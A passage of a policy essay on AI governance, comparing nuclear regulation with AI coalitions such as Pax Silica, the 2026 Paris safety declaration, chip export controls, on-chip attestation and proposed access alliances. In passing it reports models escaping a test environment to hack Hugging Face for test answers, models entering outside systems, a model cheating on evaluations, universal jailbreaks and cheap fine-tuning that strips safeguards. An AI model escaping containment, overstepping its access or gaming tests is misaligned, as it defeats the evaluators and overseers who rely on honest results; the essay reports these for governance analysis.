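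President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which criticised the NRC for trying to protect Americans from very remote risks without considering the cost. The order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and directed the agency to reconsider its radiation limits, rewrite its regulations and shrink the advisory committee on reactor safety. Three weeks later Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

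#### The arguments for and against

Supporters say the old NRC had the opposite problem to the AEC. People blamed it if a reactor failed, but not if a company never built one or if the coal plant that ran instead made people ill. By this argument, a regulator that considers only the hazards of nuclear power will be too strict, just as one rewarded for licences will be too lenient. This is a good point, and Holmström and Milgrom's model supports it, because forgone benefits are hard to measure too. Supporters can also point out that a slow review is not always careful.

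Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which challenged the AEC's cooling rules in 1971, said the new mission would push the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum of safety. Other critics worry most about independence, since a commissioner who can lose the job for displeasing the President has a personal reason to meet the deadline. In July 2025 E&E News reported that a representative of the administration's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested.

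Congress could have made the NRC more efficient without mentioning deployment in its mission. It could have given the agency more staff and firm timetables, and left another part of the government to weigh the benefits of nuclear power. The Energy Department already promotes the industry.

#### What the NRC has done since

The NRC has been rewriting its rules quickly. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page revision of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described as possibly the most consequential in a generation. It made another broad proposal in September. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the President's order was meant to refocus the agency on encouraging new nuclear power.

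In October the agency finished its first major change to the reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies can now support an application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, has demonstrated. The rule is more cautious than the "rubber stamp" report about it suggests. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC describes the rule as an additional way to demonstrate that a design is safe.

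A second rule speeds up the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence, but does not change the standards for getting one. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency wants to finish most hearings in about a year, when they often used to take several. Hearings will start as soon as the NRC accepts an objection, before staff finish their technical review. That saves months, but opponents may have to argue about an incomplete safety analysis. The chairman, Ho Nieh, called the rule another example of how the NRC is "enabling" the expansion of nuclear technology.

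In November the NRC turned its attention to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts about the Lake Erie breeder the AEC overrode in 1956. A new rule focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's own chairman supports the change, and it makes sense not to have experts review a familiar design repeatedly. But fewer outsiders will look at cases the staff consider routine, and in 1956 the staff were more optimistic than the committee.

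So far the NRC has kept its written safety standards for licences and mostly changed its procedures and timetables. The main danger is that staff will cut reviews short to meet those timetables. Outsiders can easily check whether the agency decided within 18 months, but it is much harder for them to see whether an engineer stopped asking questions a month early. They could watch how often staff reject applications or demand changes, and how often commissioners overrule staff. They will have to rely on these indirect signs for a long time, because a reactor licensed today could run for decades before a missed flaw causes an accident.

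## What do today's AI coalitions require of their members?

Even if the American nuclear regulator is in a hurry, companies must still obey its licence rules. Governments that form AI coalitions have no comparable rules to rely on. A country could keep every promise in the first two texts of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, without testing any models or reporting any accidents.

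Pax Silica has three main texts, and a government can sign one without signing the others. The second, a statement on AI opportunity, had ten more signatories than the founding declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF. Only ten governments signed the third, the San Francisco Declaration.

### What the Pax Silica texts promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers everything AI depends on, from refining minerals to data centres and advanced models. Its signatories "recognize", "believe", "support" and "encourage", and when they describe future action, they "seek", "intend" and "will endeavor". They never use "shall", the verb that made the IAEA's radiation standards binding on Iran. The closest they come to addressing safety is recognising that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity, but they do not define the phrase or ask anyone to show that a system is trustworthy.

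In June 2026 the governments of 35 countries and regions signed the second text at a summit in Washington, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, gives priority to regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on supply chains, and private investment. The word "test" appears once, in a statement that builders should be free to test, deploy and scale AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

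The San Francisco Declaration is mostly about security. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's account. The ten governments agreed on two kinds of asset to protect. The first is sensitive technology, such as software, materials and manufacturing know-how, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The account includes nothing about model testing, AI incident reporting or limits on dangerous models.

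| Commitment | Text | Verb | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | December 2025 | "will endeavor" | Adoption |
| Build trusted networks and data centres | December 2025 | "seek" | Adoption and security |
| Cooperate more on economic and national security | December 2025 | "intend" | Security |
| Champion pro-growth regulation | June 2026 | "aim to" | Adoption |
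| Deepen cooperation on energy, minerals and chips | June 2026 | "plan to" | Adoption |
| Export AI technology jointly to partner countries | June 2026 | "will also explore" | Adoption |
| Safeguard sensitive technology and infrastructure as a "shared endeavour" | November 2026 | "affirm" | Security |

Even the security promises are loose, since each San Francisco signatory still decides for itself which technologies to control. The signatories set no common control list and created no binding system of export restrictions against China, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

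A stricter version of the December declaration seems to have existed. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a text in which the governments seek to build "only" trusted networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". It also calls for "coordinating" the enforcement of each country's technology controls. The copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website has milder wording, including "cooperation" instead of "coordinating", and omits a tribute to President Trump and language aimed at China. The governments probably softened the text, though it is unclear whether they did so before or after the first signing. Neither version has a safety clause.

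### Safety promises without access

Six days before the San Francisco signing, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that is mostly about safety (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign.

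The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, particularly for cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of human control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers committed to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut a model down, including while they are training it or using it internally. That last promise is the most demanding, because most safety rules apply only when a company releases a product.

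Other promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it doesn't have to give them more. Under a heading that commits everyone to incident reporting and early warning, the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Developers also "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open models, but they don't promise to do anything about it.

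The declaration commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment requires little in countries that have no such standards. The declaration also sets no limit on model capabilities.

Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the Paris and San Francisco declarations. At least three other Paris signatories, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, belong to Pax Silica. The US government signed only the San Francisco declaration, although several leading US AI companies signed the Paris one.

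A country could ignore its Paris safety commitments and still keep its place in Pax Silica, along with its chance of access to American technology. The IAEA's Statute contains both the offer of nuclear help and the duties that come with it. For AI, governments have put the offer and the safety duties in separate documents with different signatories.

### The conditions in licences and contracts

Buyers of advanced American chips face firmer terms than the declarations contain. Under US law, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export controlled chips, and the department can attach conditions. In November 2025 it allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on the condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

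Violating export controls can also bring large penalties. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. No government has fined a company that much for exporting an AI system that turned out to be unsafe.

One export rule required independent testing of chips. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, if a laboratory in the United States had first confirmed that the chips in each shipment were no more powerful than the licence allowed. The buyer also had to show that it had adequate security procedures. Similar testing could in principle apply to AI models, but the department did not require it.

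#### The AI exports programme

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose a package for a particular country or region. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, applications and measures for the "security and cybersecurity" of the models. Successful groups can get help from government lenders and diplomats, and must obey export controls and rules on who may use the technology.

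A government that lends money to an exporter is well placed to ask for safety evidence, much as Gavi asks for WHO's approval before it pays for a vaccine. Trump's order doesn't require any. A hospital that buys an American package would have some assurance that hackers cannot easily get into the model, but none that the model gives sound medical advice. The companies might well test that themselves, since they would lose customers over a dangerous product.

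The Commerce Secretary heads both the department's export controls and its exports programme. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review licence applications, which is some protection against a Secretary who cares mostly about sales.

#### Checking where the chips are

Licences are hard to enforce after delivery, because smugglers can move chips to another country. One remedy would give each chip a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot copy. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its key and return it. The signature would prove which chip had answered, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replied within ten milliseconds would have to be within 1,000 kilometres.

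In 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips, and Nvidia developed optional software that could estimate a chip's position. Location checks can detect diversion without the expense of sending inspectors. But they show only where a chip is, not what a chip in a licensed data centre is running.

Pax Silica's own verification project concerns cargo. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a State Department plan for a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama, that would use cryptographic records and AI risk scores to speed trusted shipments through customs. The department proposed up to $50 million for it, but the official listing estimated funding at $0. By mid-November the outlet had found no evidence that the department had chosen anyone to build it. The outlet also could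 not establish how much of a separate $250 million Pax Silica Fund, announced in March, was actual spending.

The cargo scheme includes a workable penalty. A company that failed the checks would lose its fast lane through customs. That loss is modest, like the freeze on new routes that the FAA imposes on foreign airlines, so officials would probably be willing to use the penalty.

#### Microsoft and G42

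One private deal comes closer to imposing a safety condition. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped develop. The agreement is legally binding and commits both companies to developing and using AI securely and responsibly. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London.

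The agreement is weak because Microsoft would have to penalise G42, a company that it part-owns and earns more from as it grows. American officials can put pressure on both companies because G42 needs export licences, but their main concern has been to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands.

### China's offer

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders that November. China presents it as a body open to every country, with particular help for poorer ones, and contrasts it with American alliances. The day after the San Francisco Declaration became public, a foreign ministry spokesperson said there should be no closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to 观察者网. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's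 science ministry, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

China published a 13-point action plan on the same day as Li's proposal. It devotes more space to safety than the Pax Silica texts do, and calls for risk assessment, shared information about threats and a system that matches rules to levels of risk. But its wording is no stronger. It urges governments to "explore" and "promote" these measures, and provides for no inspector or penalty. Li left the new organisation's membership terms and powers for later negotiation.

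China's domestic rules generally require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political and other prohibited content, and to register with the internet regulator. Those rules do not protect a clinic in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model, and the clinic accepts few conditions beyond the model's licence.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but exempt access through websites and programming interfaces, along with anything already public as open source. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

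The Chinese system looks much like the American one. Both governments issue broad, non-binding statements of friendship and use legal controls to decide who gets the technology. The Chinese offer includes more safety language, but China has less control over what recipients do because so many Chinese models are free to download.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first international AI summit was about safety. In November 2023, representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Like Pax Silica, the declaration was non-binding, but it gave priority to the dangers of AI. The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute at about the same time.

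The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to limiting dangerous models. Sixteen companies, later joined by others, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds the companies set themselves. No outsider could penalise them for changing a threshold.

At the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government objected partly because the text did too little about national security, so its refusal does not show that it had lost interest in the risks.

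India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The final declaration dealt mainly with access and development, and roughly ninety countries and organisations endorsed it, this time including the United States. Leading companies made voluntary promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. India joined Pax Silica on the summit's last day, sooner than many had expected, according to Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026).

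The change of subject was reasonable for India and many other countries. A government whose citizens can barely use AI in their own languages has more urgent concerns than a model escaping human control. Testing models in Hindi or Swahili is also safety work, since a safeguard that works in English can fail in another language.

The trend has been mixed. The signatories of the November 2026 Paris declaration presented it as part of a series that included the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Evian and a UN Security Council session on AI that September. Governments are discussing dangerous models again, but the United States, home to most of the companies that build the strongest ones, did not sign the declaration.

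### What the renamed institutes still do

The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the 2025 Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The network that links these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

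The British institute still reports serious weaknesses in AI systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it tested. It also reported progress, since its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for an earlier model and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. An agency under pressure to make AI look attractive would probably not publicize that it had jailbroken every system. The institute also continues to fund research on keeping AI under human control.

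So the new name is weak evidence that the work became softer. The institute lacks power, as it did when its name included "safety". Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and it cannot delay a release or compel a fix.

CAISI's position is less comfortable because the Commerce Department told it both to evaluate national security risks and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's harshest published evaluation in 2025 was of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found far more likely than American models to comply with malicious requests.

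The finding about DeepSeek may be accurate, and CAISI also tests American products. In 2025 it found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. Still, a foreign buyer has reason to wonder whether CAISI would publish an equally harsh report on an American model while the department was helping to export it.

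### Is a loose coalition a good start?

Defenders of Pax Silica think its looseness is an advantage. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls it a hub-and-spoke model, in which the United States makes a general declaration with all its partners and a separate agreement with each. The United States can therefore ask one country for minerals, another for chip factories and a third for engineers. A single treaty would have to fit all of them and take years to negotiate. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months.

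They can also argue that trust has to come first. The State Department said the San Francisco Declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers some support for this argument. Its guidelines on nuclear exports have never been legally binding, yet its members made them much stricter in 1992, fourteen years after first agreeing on them.

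Pax Silica has no safety condition to extend, however much its members come to trust one another. The nuclear exporters, by contrast, began by requiring safeguards on whatever they sold and later extended that requirement, and the ozone treaty began with limits that its members could tighten. Adding a safety condition to Pax Silica would also require persuading governments that joined on the understanding that regulation should be light.

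Critics inside the coalition worry about the commitments it does contain. Before the San Francisco meeting, EU countries complained about vague definitions, the US use of the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave supply security and opportunities for European business as the EU's reasons for joining in June.

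The fear for European law seems exaggerated so far. A promise to "aim to" champion pro-growth regulation is as hard to enforce as a promise to "endeavor" to share technology, and no member has to repeal anything. Pressure is more likely to be informal. An American official who dislikes a proposed safety rule can now remind the other government of what it signed, and the working group on policy frameworks provides a regular occasion to do so. Smaller countries hoping for chips would find such reminders harder to ignore than the EU.

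Members of Pax Silica have promised to share advanced models, export AI together and favour light regulation, all of which affect how safely people use AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) treats the coalition as an attempt to compete with China on supply chains and assesses whether it will work. On that view, it is unfair to criticise the pact for lacking safety rules, since it was not designed to provide them. That objection would be stronger if the pact covered only minerals and ports.

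The American government does pay attention to dangerous models. Helberg told reporters in June that it took a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced ones, and that month it had made Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of them. It used its own export powers, not Pax Silica, whose other members had no agreed standard for judging the decision.

### The four questions

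| | Pax Silica texts | US chip licences | Paris Declaration, 2026 | China's proposed organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written duty with legal force? | No | Yes, on security | No | No |
| Does someone else check? | No | Partly | Promised, "where appropriate" | No |
| Does breach cost anything? | No | Yes | Only reputation | No |
| Is the decision free of the promoters? | Nobody decides | Partly | Nobody decides | Nobody decides |

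Chip licences come closest to enforceable obligations, but they contain almost nothing about safety. Compliance checks are only partial because the US Commerce Department has few officials abroad and relies heavily on reports from sellers and buyers.

The Paris Declaration, by contrast, covers the right subject but is not binding. Governments that signed it could make its terms binding without a new treaty by writing them into their own laws, and companies that signed could do so by writing them into contracts with customers. The first promise to watch is the one to publish evaluations in a standard format, because anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies' models are missing from it.

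## What could an AI access alliance demand and enforce?

Since Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative in 2023, researchers have outlined several ways to make safety a condition of access to AI. The proposals differ in who gets the technology, who must meet the safety obligations and what the alliance could withhold.

### Four designs

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes an alliance whose members would make three commitments. Each member would regulate the most advanced AI systems that companies develop or use on its territory, following a shared standard meant only to prevent global catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. The countries that gain most from AI would pay to spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would help keep dangerous systems, and the means to build them,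 away from outsiders.

The benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulating. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start and to choose what they need, such as subsidised models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. A central body would publish the standards and each government would put them into national law. Inspectors and other members would check that countries complied, and the alliance could expel any that did not, cutting them off from advanced chips and software.

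O'Keefe relies on national law because governments are unlikely to let an international body regulate their companies directly. O'Keefe admits that, under this approach, governments may go easy on companies they need for military advantage. The United States would face that temptation more than any other member.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more heavily on chip export controls. An International AI Agency would write standards, check that countries follow them and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the Agency had not found compliant. National rules would tighten in stages, with companies first notifying the regulator before a large training run, later submitting a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps needing permission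 to release the finished model.

Belfield deliberately copies the IAEA's dual mandate but leaves chip exporters to impose penalties, much as ICAO leaves that to national governments. This helps only if the exporters act on a bad report even when they would rather make the sale.

The penalty could hurt because chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that lost its supply would soon fall behind. Belfield assumes that the strongest models will keep needing huge numbers of new chips, and says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need. That assumption already looks doubtful, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under export restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it said rivalled the leading ones at a fraction of the cost (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

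*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford research group, starts from the needs of poorer countries. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines sharing money, transferring technology and skills, and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities.

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which came out of a related workshop, offers more specific ideas. It recommends shared public datasets and models, licences that open up companies' models on responsible terms, and a review of AI's effects in poorer countries after release. Harms there, such as biometric surveillance, are poorly documented. The review would have no enforcement power, but an alliance that did would need its evidence.

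Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's schemes, most countries would remain customers of a few foreign companies. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, argues that mid-sized economies should build their own models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues including Hatz, sets out a more detailed plan. Members would pool computers, researchers and data, divide the costs and get guaranteed access to the results.

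The cost is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion. In a podcast written up by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, puts the cost of a full programme at something like $500 billion over four years. Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' AI computing capacity. New methods let data centres in several countries train one model together, but nobody has yet shown that the newest ones work at the scale of the largest models.

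An alliance could make AI safer by giving members a say in how developers train and test the models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. The governments setting the limits would have spent billions to catch up and would want a competitive model soon. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding the technology. This difficulty would protect members from being cut off for political reasons, but also from being cut off for ignoring the safety rules.

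### Why suppliers should owe the main duties

Most members of an access alliance would use frontier models without building any, so conditions on recipients alone would miss the developers, who have the most control. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found three cases of its models getting into outside organisations' systems. Promises from recipients such as health ministries could not have prevented these incidents.

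Suppliers are the ones who can test a model before release, protect its weights and correct its faults, but they may not want to be required to. Vaccine makers submit to WHO prequalification because UN agencies buy so much of what they sell. An AI alliance that bought for dozens of governments could offer a similar incentive, but the leading AI companies have plenty of other customers, so purchasing power would probably work better on smaller suppliers. For the largest ones, O'Keefe's approach of using the law of the company's home country looks stronger, provided that country joins the alliance.

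### What the alliance could take back

The conditions an alliance can enforce depend on what it shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table divides these further.

| What members share | A condition that fits | How to check | Can the alliance end access? |
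|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend part of it on testing and oversight | Audited accounts | Yes, for payments not yet made |
| Applications, such as a program that reads chest X-rays | Pass an accuracy test on local patients | Specialists re-read a sample | Yes, if the supplier hosts the program |
| Hosted models | Stay within agreed uses and report incidents | An outside auditor reads the host's records | Yes, at once |
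| Cloud computing | Train no powerful model without approval | The provider watches for large training runs | Yes, at once |
| Chips | Keep them at approved sites | A registry, random audits and on-chip checks | No, but it can stop new supplies |
| Model weights | Test the model before release | Very hard after the download | No, but it can withhold newer versions |

Money is the easiest benefit to control, because donors can pay in stages, as they did when Russia closed its CFC factories. Recipients may prefer it too, since they can spend it on whatever they lack most. But the amounts may be too small to influence anyone. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's aid target in 2023.

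Strict conditions suit narrow applications, because an alliance can specify exactly what the program should do. For example, a program that reads X-rays would fail the condition if it missed too many tuberculosis cases. Dennis and colleagues also think narrow programs are harder to misuse than general models, and recommend sharing them now.

The supplier of a hosted model can filter requests, keep records and block users. But many suppliers let customers *fine-tune* a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A condition on hosted access should therefore require the supplier to retest a model whenever a customer changes it.

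A recipient of cloud computing has more freedom, since it can run any software on the rented machines. The provider can still notice a large training run without reading the recipient's data, because such a run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. It would probably not notice fine-tuning as small as Qi's.

Chips are physical goods, so the alliance can count them but can't easily recall them. Belfield suggests a registry that records each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal, and thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, would be enough to start it. Smuggling is a problem. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

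An alliance has almost no control over model weights once they are downloaded, so it has to impose any real conditions before then. Open weights greatly benefit countries that cannot train models, because they can adapt a downloaded one to their own languages and run it cheaply. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists such benefits, but notes that they do not settle whether a developer should release a particular model. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a government can back a fully open model. An alliance should probably share weights freely when tests find no dangerous capabilities, and offer the strongest models only through hosted services.

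Refusing access has risks too. Gomes argues that when governments restrict AI and offer nothing in its place, users turn to smuggled chips, unmonitored local copies and foreign providers with looser rules. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of them where auditors can see their use. An alliance that wants to control open weights therefore needs a hosted service good enough that most users do not seek alternatives.

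### What a chip can prove

A contract can forbid a data centre from training a powerful model, but outsiders cannot see what its computers are doing. Several researchers want to build some of the compliance checks into the chips. Location checks help to find smuggled chips, and Belfield describes other features that would restrict what owners can do with their chips.

- A networking limit slows the connections between chips. The owner can still use them in small groups, but cannot easily join thousands of them to train a frontier model.
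- An expiring licence makes the chip depend on a small extra processor that needs a fresh, digitally signed permit. Without one, the chip slows down or stops.
- Shared control lets a large training run begin only after several parties, such as the owner and two governments, have signed for it.

Gomes puts more weight on *attestation*, in which a chip reports what it is running and signs the report with a secret key. Suppose the alliance has approved a medical model and calculated a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The ministry's chip calculates the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and sends back a signed copy. If the codes match, the ministry is running the approved model, and the alliance has learned nothing about the patients.

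If the fingerprints differ, the alliance knows only that somebody changed the model. The ministry may have taught it a local dialect or removed its safeguards, and somebody would have to test the new version to find out what changed. A match shows which model is running but not whether people are using it well.

The technology is also unfinished. Chips already in use lack most of these features and will keep working for years. Owners can try to tamper with chips held in their own buildings, and O'Keefe says nobody knows how well the mechanisms would withstand a determined state. Networking limits may lose some of their value as engineers learn to train models across distant data centres. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope the same progress will help Europe.

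Expiring licences are the most powerful of these tools and the most troubling. A hospital's chips could stop working because of a software fault or a stolen signing key, or because the government that issues the licences withheld them to get something unrelated to safety. Few countries would put such chips in their hospitals unless they shared control of the licences.

### Coercion and dependence

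Dennis and colleagues describe several ways a leading country could use AI sharing to pressure others. It could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could offer generous terms at first, wait until other countries' public services relied on its models, and then threaten to switch them off. Even sincere safety rules can entrench inequality. The NPT made the world safer, but many countries without nuclear weapons resent the permanent divide it created.

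A cut-off in June 2026 showed the danger. On 2 June Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find software flaws for defenders or attackers. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, regardless of how they had used the model. It lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say the official reason proved overstated.

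Rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes such episodes more likely. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that this rivalry already significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. A recipient may reasonably suspect that a "safety" condition is really meant to keep it away from the other side's technology.

Some of this pressure comes from how an alliance writes its terms. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tanks that advise the G7, recommends binding rights of access and continuity clauses, which oblige a supplier to keep a service running. An alliance could write a safety condition as a narrow exception to such a right, with listed grounds and an appeal. *Voice and Access in AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends involving poorer countries in designing the arrangements. A condition looks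 much less like coercion if it also binds the supplier and the recipient helped to write it.

Leaving access out of safety agreements would not be fairer, because countries would take on duties without getting the benefits. The peace-technology foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding rules on extreme AI risks will not win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain.

Recipients can also improve their position. Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests that mid-sized countries trade a speciality, such as a key part of the chip supply chain, for guaranteed long-term access. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends import deals with several suppliers, backed by weaker domestic models, and warns against building frontier models at all costs. This approach would be far cheaper than a full partnership.

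A member with a better alternative to the alliance also loses less from a safety suspension, which weakens enforcement. Suppliers can remedy this by agreeing on a few common conditions, as the nuclear exporters did with safeguards. Some loss of enforcement is still worth accepting, because countries will be slow to join an alliance whose penalties work only on members with no alternative supplier.

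### Would the standard be empty?

Experts disagree on what makes an AI model safe, and O'Keefe calls the content of the standard an open question. Tests can also mislead. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that in June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, could not reliably measure an OpenAI model's abilities because the model cheated so much on tests. A certificate based on such tests could do harm if it made buyers less careful.

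An alliance can begin with duties that don't require it to define a safe model. It can require suppliers to let outsiders test their models, publish the results, report accidents and stay able to make corrections. An inspector can tell whether a supplier has done each of these. The IAEA imposed a duty of this kind in 1988, when it required a safety analysis from Iran.

Testing for a particular danger is also easier than certifying safety in general. O'Keefe would have evaluators check each new model for specific dangerous capabilities and leave models that lack those capabilities to national law. For a narrow use, the standard can be numerical. For example, a triage model should miss no more emergencies than experienced nurses do, which a hospital can measure.

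These replies do not cover a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. The alliance would have to rely on incident reports and the ability to withdraw such a model, which is another reason to host the strongest models instead of handing over their weights.

### A sample clause

The invented coalition that offered a health ministry a triage model could put most of these ideas into one article of its contract:

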